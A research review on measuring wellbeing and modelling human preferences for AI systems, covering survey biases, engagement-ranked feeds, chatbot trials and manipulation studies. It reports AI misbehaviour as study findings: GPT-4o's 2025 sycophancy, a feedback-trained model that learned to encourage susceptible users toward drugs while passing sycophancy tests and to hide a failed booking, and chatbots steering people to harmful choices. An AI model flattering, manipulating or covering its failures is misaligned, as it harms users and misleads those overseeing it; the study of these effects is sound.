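People also differ in how they use a scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 online respondents for 0-to-100 ratings of things that should get the same answer from everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. Two numbers described each person's use of the scale fairly well. A "shifter" moves all of a person's answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together.

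When Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues removed random error and differences in how people use rating scales from wellbeing reports, the variance between people fell by more than half. An assistant that gave the most help to users with the lowest scores would therefore give some of it to people who score low only because they tend to choose low numbers. The correction is incomplete, because someone may use the scale like everyone else when rating circles but still be reluctant to call their life satisfying. The researchers estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question.

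Comparing a person only with their own earlier answers removes any constant shift, but shifts aren't entirely constant. Only about half of the variation in shifts persisted when people took a second survey, typically seven weeks later.

The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Suppose one daily routine leaves someone at 6 out of 10 every day, while another alternates between 3 and 10. The second has the higher average, 6.5. But if each step above 6 is worth 30% less than each step below it, a 10 is worth only 8.8, so the second routine's average falls to 5.9 and the first routine is better.

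Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, score such distortions from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole distance. The distortion in this example scores only about 0.06. Most people's steps in their experiments were close to equal, but small departures can still matter. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 28,000 wellbeing estimates from 73 economics papers and found that a plausible distortion could reverse the direction of about 25% of them. If the answers show only which of two states is better, not by how much, the share rises to about 60%.

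The effects of unemployment and income usually kept the same direction, but their relative size varied a lot. A system can therefore learn from surveys, with some confidence, that losing a job is bad for people, but not how much extra money would make up for it. An assistant needs to know relative sizes like this whenever it has to weigh one good thing against another.

Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal values on the response scale, and that education helps predict who does. Ignoring this habit makes the benefits of schooling and income look smaller than they are. *The comparability of subjective scales* tentatively defends treating different people's answers as comparable. That assumption may be reasonable for large groups, but it is riskier for an assistant that serves one person, because one person's response habits won't average out.

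### Choosing the less happy option

Even a system that corrected all of these errors and measured happiness perfectly might miss some of what people want. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows 6. They asked which option people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Both answers depend on the same beliefs about the future, so wrong forecasts can't easily explain a difference between them.

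The answers matched 83% of the time. The mismatches mostly went in one direction, as these results from Cornell students show. The results exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Option expected to bring more happiness | Option chosen instead | Share who did this | Share who did the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with more sleep | Job with more pay | 23% | 1% |
| More sociable college | More selective college | 22% | 3% |
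| Following a passion | Practical career | 35% | 3% |
| Apple | Orange | 3% | 2% |

The fruit question was a check on the method, since little besides enjoyment depends on which fruit a person chooses. The career and college questions were based on decisions that students had described as important in their lives.

Benjamin and colleagues asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life, to find out what people gained by giving up happiness. After allowing for happiness, the ones that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Happiness still mattered much more than any of these. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points in the strength of the choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.08 for control.

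People sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less happy. If their considered choices are a guide to what is good for them, this is evidence against equating wellbeing with happiness. Students who choose a practical career over one they expect to make them happier apparently think that purpose or status is worth some happiness. In a small pilot, some students chose a world with expanded freedoms for women even though they expected to be happier without those freedoms. Fewer chose a world without the freedoms while expecting to be happier with them.

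A defender of happiness can reply that these choices are mistakes. Hsee explains similar results this way, arguing that people overvalue pay and other things they can count. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. The defender can answer that people seldom notice their own biases. Lack of self-control, at least, seems a poor explanation, because the results held when Benjamin and colleagues asked what people would *want* themselves to choose instead of what they would choose.

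The defender can also say that someone who puts their family first knowingly gives up some of their own wellbeing. This explains the family happiness case well but is less convincing for purpose and control, which are features of the person's own life. Arguing that purpose brings happiness later doesn't help much either, because students who judged their happiness over "life as a whole" had as many mismatches as those who judged the next few minutes.

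The choices were hypothetical, and asking both questions together may have exaggerated the differences. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and expected wellbeing was about a third smaller. Because a gap remained, designers still have to decide whether the wish for a practical career belongs in the reward function or in the planner, and they can't determine this from a happiness survey.

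### Wellbeing reports as a signal for AI systems

Developers have started to use people's feelings to train and test AI systems, mostly over short periods. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a chatbot's answer will get a "love" reaction. When a user expressed thanks, the model scored a reply wishing them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity" above a plainer one. When a user said hello, it scored a reply saying it had been nice chatting above one asking how they were. This is probably because people often give "love" reactions at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to score goodbyes highly. A "love" reaction is a much cruder measure than a wellbeing survey, but a system trained on end-of-conversation mood could also learn to favor goodbyes.

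*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) used momentary reports for evaluation. People felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The study did not establish whether the benefit lasts.

Longer follow-ups have given mixed results. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while others only had a casual conversation with it. Two weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed personal topics said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing was not significantly better than the other group's. A system that learned from whether people took its advice would have counted these conversations as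 a success.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an AI app designed to improve wellbeing. The trial followed students at several institutions for a semester and found benefits for mindfulness and flourishing. When asked what using the app was like, 58% of participants mentioned better wellbeing unprompted. But people who know an app is meant to make them feel better may be inclined to say it did.

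Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose training on such reports. Their optional chatbot mode would aim at users' long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer follow-up surveys days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would train it on them only after validating the answers. Nobody has yet trained a system this way.

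A major difficulty is working out which answers in which conversations affected a person's wellbeing. Suppose one style of advice raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 2. A trial with one survey answer per person would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas every comparison in RLHF provides a usable label.

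Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get a denser signal. The easiest is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. A developer could also train a model to predict the user's outcome from part of a conversation. The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by their later results, such as how much users regret them. The first option builds psychological theory back into the system. The other two depend on later reports, which are affected by problems with memory and with how people use rating scales.

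They also recognise that surveys are a privacy risk and that a chatbot which pursues someone's wellbeing may become paternalistic. They propose letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant would explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

### What a wellbeing model would still need

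Measuring wellbeing lets a designer leave out some psychology. If former smokers reliably report better lives than they did before quitting, a system can learn that quitting tends to be good for people without explaining why anyone buys cigarettes. To interpret those reports, though, it needs a model of how people remember their experiences, how quickly they adapt and how they use scales. It also has to represent purpose, control and whatever else its designers decide to count besides happiness.

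To help people, the system still needs to model how they choose. Suppose it has correctly concluded that two smokers would be better off quitting. A sophisticated smoker, who foresees the temptation to smoke, may only need help finding somewhere smoke-free to spend the evening, but a naive one, who doesn't foresee it, will turn that help down and go to the bar. Unless the system models this difference, it will give one of them useless advice.

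## The record of recommender systems and chatbots

Companies with millions of users rarely rely on wellbeing surveys to guide their products. Social media platforms rank posts largely by how likely each user is to click, reply or keep watching, and chatbot developers learn partly from users' ratings of answers. Both practices assume a very simple model of people, in which they spend time on what is good for them and approve of answers that help them. The record of these products shows how well that model works with real users, though the evidence is messier than an experiment's because companies change several things at once.

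### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be safe. A platform is in the host's position, except that it can measure only how much people consume.

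In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in a feed is worth v on average to the reflective side and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness".

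A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, losing W on each. Adding the phases together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
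|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last two feeds keep users for the same length of time, but one gives them no benefit and the other gives them twice the original benefit. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two, even if its only goal is its users' welfare.

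If p rises above two-thirds in this example, a visit leaves the user worse off. The user's reflective side foresees this and stays away, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. That might explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A naive user, who doesn't foresee getting hooked, would keep coming back. With p at 3/4, such a user would view five items per visit and lose 1 overall, but the platform would see only the high engagement and count it as success.

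The right remedy depends on the content. Suppose that, on average, one item in five is a reminder to take a break. Each reminder takes as long as a video, has no value in itself, doesn't tempt the user to keep watching and doesn't change the user's interest in the feed. In the very moreish feed, the reminders raise the benefit from 0 to about 0.36, because they give the user's reflective side a chance to leave. In the feed that stays interesting for longer, they cut the benefit from 4 to 3, because they only waste time.

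Removing everything moreish can be a mistake, since the funniest videos may be the hardest to stop watching. For example, if the average value of an item is 2 + 2p and q is 1/2, the benefit rises from 2 when nothing is moreish (p = 0) to a maximum of 3 when p is 1/2.

A platform needs evidence besides session length to find out which kind of content it has. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay, or check whether they leave as soon as a reminder interrupts them. It could also count visitors, because longer visits by fewer people suggest moreish content.

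The model contains little psychology, but Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. The model is also purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence of how often real feeds resemble chips.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter (now X) let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users in February 2023. They showed each user the tweets in random order and asked how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

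The differences between the feeds, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
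| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ones the engagement-based algorithm selected. The simple human model failed on political tweets, where the algorithm favoured angry ones and users said they would rather have had the chronological selection. This fits the idea that engagement is a good signal of what people want for some content and a bad one for other content.

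An alternative to ranking by engagement is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty the user had judged. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Users' opinions of the other side were not significantly better than with the engagement feed.

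Some hostility towards opponents remains when people are asked directly what they want, so it isn't only an impulse they would disown on reflection. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, users saw much less hostile content and no more content from their own side than before. This rule goes beyond modelling the user because it also gives weight to the effect on other people.

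The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real platform might find more civil tweets from the other side. The audit also measured users only at single moments, while experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about political opponents.

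### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, but thumbs-up ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in 2025. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

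According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings probably weren't the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it.

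Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, if people tend to approve of flattery, their approval will mislead the company when it tests a model as well as when it trains one.

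Experiments support this explanation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, including one about real conflicts in their lives, participants rated sycophantic answers higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but the answers made them less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

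After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user data look good. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

Whether long-term satisfaction is a better signal depends on how people's reactions change with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned people to versions at random.

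In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. But people who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future.

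About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one. The pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, since it comes from trends in ratings over a single month.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health over four weeks. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny benefit or harm. A developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people like warmth. Training on ratings from the twentieth session would reduce this error, but those ratings would still favour the warmer versions, even though warmth did not measurably improve emotional health.

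*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who spent longer with it each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

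*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice and likewise found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. The study has the same weakness, because people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to an AI companion.

Averages across users can hide the people a chatbot affects most. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A reward model fitted to everyone's ratings would mostly reflect the preferences of people who aren't at risk of dependence.

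The best evidence on the effect of chatbot use comes from an experiment that took chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People also reported more in-person contact, but did not spend significantly more time working. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

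These effects are small and were self-reported by participants who knew which group they were in. The follow-up two weeks later found a loneliness gap of 0.16 standard deviations, but it included only 442 of the 625 participants. The likely mechanism is that the break led people to ask each other for help instead of the chatbot. 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to it.

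If that is the reason, ratings of answers could never have revealed the problem. Each answer may have been excellent, and the user may have been right to approve of it. But the user missed a conversation with a colleague, and a model of people that covers only their reactions to answers cannot represent that loss.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both published rules that ask chatbots to consider more about people than clicks and ratings show. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goals behind it, the unstated standards an answer should meet, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. It also warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

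Anthropic's guidance for Claude accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while caring that they have other sources of support. This resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the preferences of a person's reflective side are the real ones.

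The constitution also tries to limit how far Claude acts on its own view of what is good for someone. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, told Axios that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on the user's control. OpenAI summarises the approach as helping users make their own best decisions. A model should try to understand their goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback, without steering them towards an agenda. Under its rules, models should not flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

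Both sets of rules therefore require the model to know many of the same facts, such as a person's goals and their ties to other people. Anthropic's rules depend more on predicting what someone would endorse after reflection, which requires more knowledge of psychology than asking them about their goals. Neither company supplies a formula for how cravings, habits or loneliness affect what people ask for, so the model has to work that out from what it learned about people in training.

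Written rules are weak evidence of how models behave. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. OpenAI says in the October edition that its models don't yet fully reflect the rules, and Anthropic says that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, a trend the rules were meant to resist. The typical 2025 model was closest to the moderately warm version that had produced the most attachment in their trial. Those models came out before the 2026 constitution, so the trend cannot show whether the newer rules work.

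Anthropic publishes its own tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how often it tells users what they want to hear. These tests measure Claude's answers. Finding out whether those answers leave people better off would take trials like the ones by Kirk and Zhao, with follow-up of more than a few weeks.

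## Evidence that knowledge of biases can be used against people

An assistant that knows when a smoker usually has cravings could suggest a walk then, but a tobacco company could use the same knowledge to time its advertisements. Designers therefore have a reason to leave irrationality out of a human model, even though simulations show that modelling a bias can make the inferred values more accurate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting chatbots to individual users, but concedes that a model that understands a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could manipulate that user.

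### A recommender that learns people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make the case for withholding knowledge of people's biases from a system. A system that knows only what people value has to give them something they value to get anything from them, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses can achieve its goal only by exploiting them.

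They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones. Its goal is for the user to watch the video to the end. Each video has ten features with values between 0 and 1. Five relate to what people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five are tricks for holding attention, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five tastes and five weaknesses on the same scales. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

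exp(−d² − e²)

where d is the mismatch between the video and the user's tastes, and e is the mismatch between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. If both are zero, the user is certain to watch.

Only the match with the user's tastes does the user any good. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100d², and whatever else the user might have done is worth 0, so a video wastes their time if d² is above 0.1. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users:

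| What the system knows at first | Goal | Videos watched | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and weaknesses | Views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Tastes only | Views | Rises towards 77% | Least harmful at first, then falls towards −2.4 |
| Weaknesses only | Views | Rises towards 77% | Most harmful at first, then improves towards −2.4 |
| Nothing | Views | Under 40% at first, then rises | In between, then approaches −2.4 |
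| Tastes and weaknesses | Best match with tastes | About 46% | About +3 |

The −2.4 follows from the formula. A 77% chance of watching means that d² + e² is about 0.26. Tastes and weaknesses count equally, so d² is half of that, about 0.13, and each video watched is worth about 10 − 13.1 = −3.1 to the user. Multiplying by 0.77 gives −2.4.

The system that starts with only the user's tastes gets as many views as the one that starts with only their weaknesses, because the formula treats tastes and weaknesses alike. The first begins with videos that suit the user fairly well, then learns from the viewing record which tricks work and chooses worse videos. The second begins with worse videos, then learns the user's tastes and chooses better ones. Withholding knowledge of weaknesses therefore protects users only for a while. In another version, the system also learns one of the user's ten numbers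 each time they reject a video, and it soon does almost as well as the fully informed system.

### Whether a system can learn values directly

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly rather than learn their biases and then infer their values from behaviour. In their simulation, among the systems that optimise for views, the one that starts with knowledge of people's tastes does the least harm.

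The size of the harm depends on the chosen numbers. If tricks affected viewing much less than tastes do, the video a user was most likely to watch would usually be close to the one they would like best. If a perfect match were worth 20 instead of 10, the fully informed system would leave users better off by about 5.3, though the aligned system would still do better, at about 7.6.

A bigger problem is that every harmful system in the simulation has the wrong goal. The aligned system has as much information as the fully informed system that aims for views, but it ignores the user's weaknesses and could help more if it used them. Suppose video A suits a user very well (d² = 0.03) but starts slowly (e² = 0.8), while video B suits them slightly less well (d² = 0.05) but has a gripping opening (e² = 0.3). The user has a 44% chance of finishing A, which is worth 7, and a 70% chance of finishing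 B, which is worth 5. The expected benefit is 3.1 for A and 3.5 for B, so a system that served the user would choose B. This assumes, as the simulation does, that exploiting weaknesses does no harm in itself. Gorman and Armstrong point out that real people may suffer from it or resent it.

The simulation also gives the recommender the user's tastes, which nobody can do for a real person. Gorman and Armstrong accept Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour doesn't reveal values without normative assumptions. One assumption they suggest is that a system should remove people's unconscious prejudices and fears from their preferences. To do that, the system would have to recognise a prejudice, which takes some knowledge of how people go wrong. Surveys don't avoid this problem, because people make predictable errors when answering them.

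One part of their argument holds despite these objections. Developers will probably find the right normative assumptions by trial and error, and the system's goal will be partly wrong until they do. Knowledge of people's weaknesses is most dangerous during that time, regardless of the exact numbers.

### Withholding psychology from a language model

The designer of a small recommender can decide which numbers it receives. Developers of language models have much less control, because their models are trained on huge collections of text that include psychology papers, sales manuals and novels. Removing the psychology papers would leave the novels, which also describe how people deceive and tempt each other. Removing them could also make a chatbot worse at comforting someone or warning them about a scam.

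*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) compared three chatbots in an experiment with 233 people. One was designed to help, the second was given a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third was given the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In hypothetical emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, people moved towards a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the first chatbot, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. Perhaps the model had already learned enough psychology, or the tactics matter little, but in either case withholding them would probably not have protected the participants.

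*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. They gave another version only a goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, the version told to manipulate used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other. It was often no better at changing what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

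Developers could still withhold facts about the individual user, but a system may be able to infer them. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) describes a small model (4 billion parameters) that infers a person's profile from a conversation. Its profiles raised another model's persuasion score by 9.1%, and in some scenarios they worked at least as well as the person's true profile. A language model assigned the scores, so the result may not carry over to real people.

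### Training on users' reactions

A system can also learn to exploit people even if its designer gives it no model of their biases. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) used KTO to repeatedly train a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to abuse drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in.

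Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could get the highest ratings only by telling the two groups apart, because most users would mark it down if it encouraged everyone, and it would lose the approval of the susceptible few if it encouraged nobody.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that it had made the booking, and the model learned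 to talk users out of the trip instead.

Real users might give much less consistent signals than these simulated ones. The background text usually hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the results held without such hints. They also see an advantage in using paid labellers, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on the average labeller, but it can't tailor them to one person's weaknesses.

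### How much personal information adds to persuasion

If knowledge of individuals makes manipulation much easier, personalised arguments should be clearly more persuasive than general ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who lacked them.

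That figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise.

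*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. It found that personalisation had a small effect, moving opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Some strategies based on psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

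*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than even championship debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because the AI systems could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

In politics, then, knowing about the individual seems to add little to a good general argument. But these studies mostly used information about people's demographics and opinions, not about their cravings, loneliness or poor self-control. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones, although other large studies found little benefit from targeting.

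Changing what people do may also work differently from changing what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and learning new information was associated with changes of opinion but not with signing. Most smokers know that smoking is bad for them and smoke anyway, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to how easily a system could exploit a craving.

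*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence yet of such strong persuasion outside experiments. This is somewhat reassuring about mass persuasion, but a system that targeted a small group, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, could be hard to notice.

### When the system changes what people want

The users in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation have fixed tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can change people's preferences. In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob values the first video at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies, he values each one at +100. Over three days, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than he would get if left alone, and every further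 day adds 100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, measured by his preferences at each moment, will therefore convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Judging by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to change him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each can either encourage bad influence or make the system too cautious. Under their most cautious rule, the system can act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off as if it did nothing, so in Bob's case it would do nothing.

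A designer can't tell from the numbers alone that converting Bob is wrong. The numbers might be the same if the videos had been a good influence, such as by teaching him to enjoy exercise, which he had always hated. The designer needs a normative assumption to tell the cases apart.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that leaving people's changeability out of a model "does more harm than good". They compare it to trying to make a decision fair by hiding people's race, which often fails because other data carry much of the same information. A system that assumes fixed preferences can still change them, and its designers will find it harder to see or prevent this. Gorman and Armstrong could reply that a model of how Bob changes would also help a system trying to convert him. Carroll and colleagues' answer is that deliberate influence is already easy, since a developer can reward the outcome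 they want. Avoiding unintended influence is harder, and they think it requires modeling how people change.

### Restricting the model, its use or the goal

Limiting what a system models is most practical for a narrow product whose designer controls all its data. The designer would also have to keep users' reactions out of training, because a system trained to increase views or approval can learn people's weaknesses from those reactions. These restrictions would make the system worse at interpreting behaviour and may not be possible for a general chatbot.

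A designer could instead restrict how the system uses its knowledge of biases. One component could use a model of biases to infer a person's tastes from their behaviour, and pass only the tastes to a second component that chooses videos. If the second component in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation had no access to the videos' tricks or the viewing record, it would have to pick the video with the smallest d to get the most views, as the aligned system does. Users would gain about 3 on average, even though the component would still be maximising views. A chatbot is harder to divide in this way, because the same network interprets what the user says and writes the reply.

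The law can also restrict how knowledge of biases is used. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A recommender that wasted a little of everyone's time each day might not meet that threshold. Banning particular tactics would not be enough either, because how often a model uses them is a poor guide to how much it influences people.

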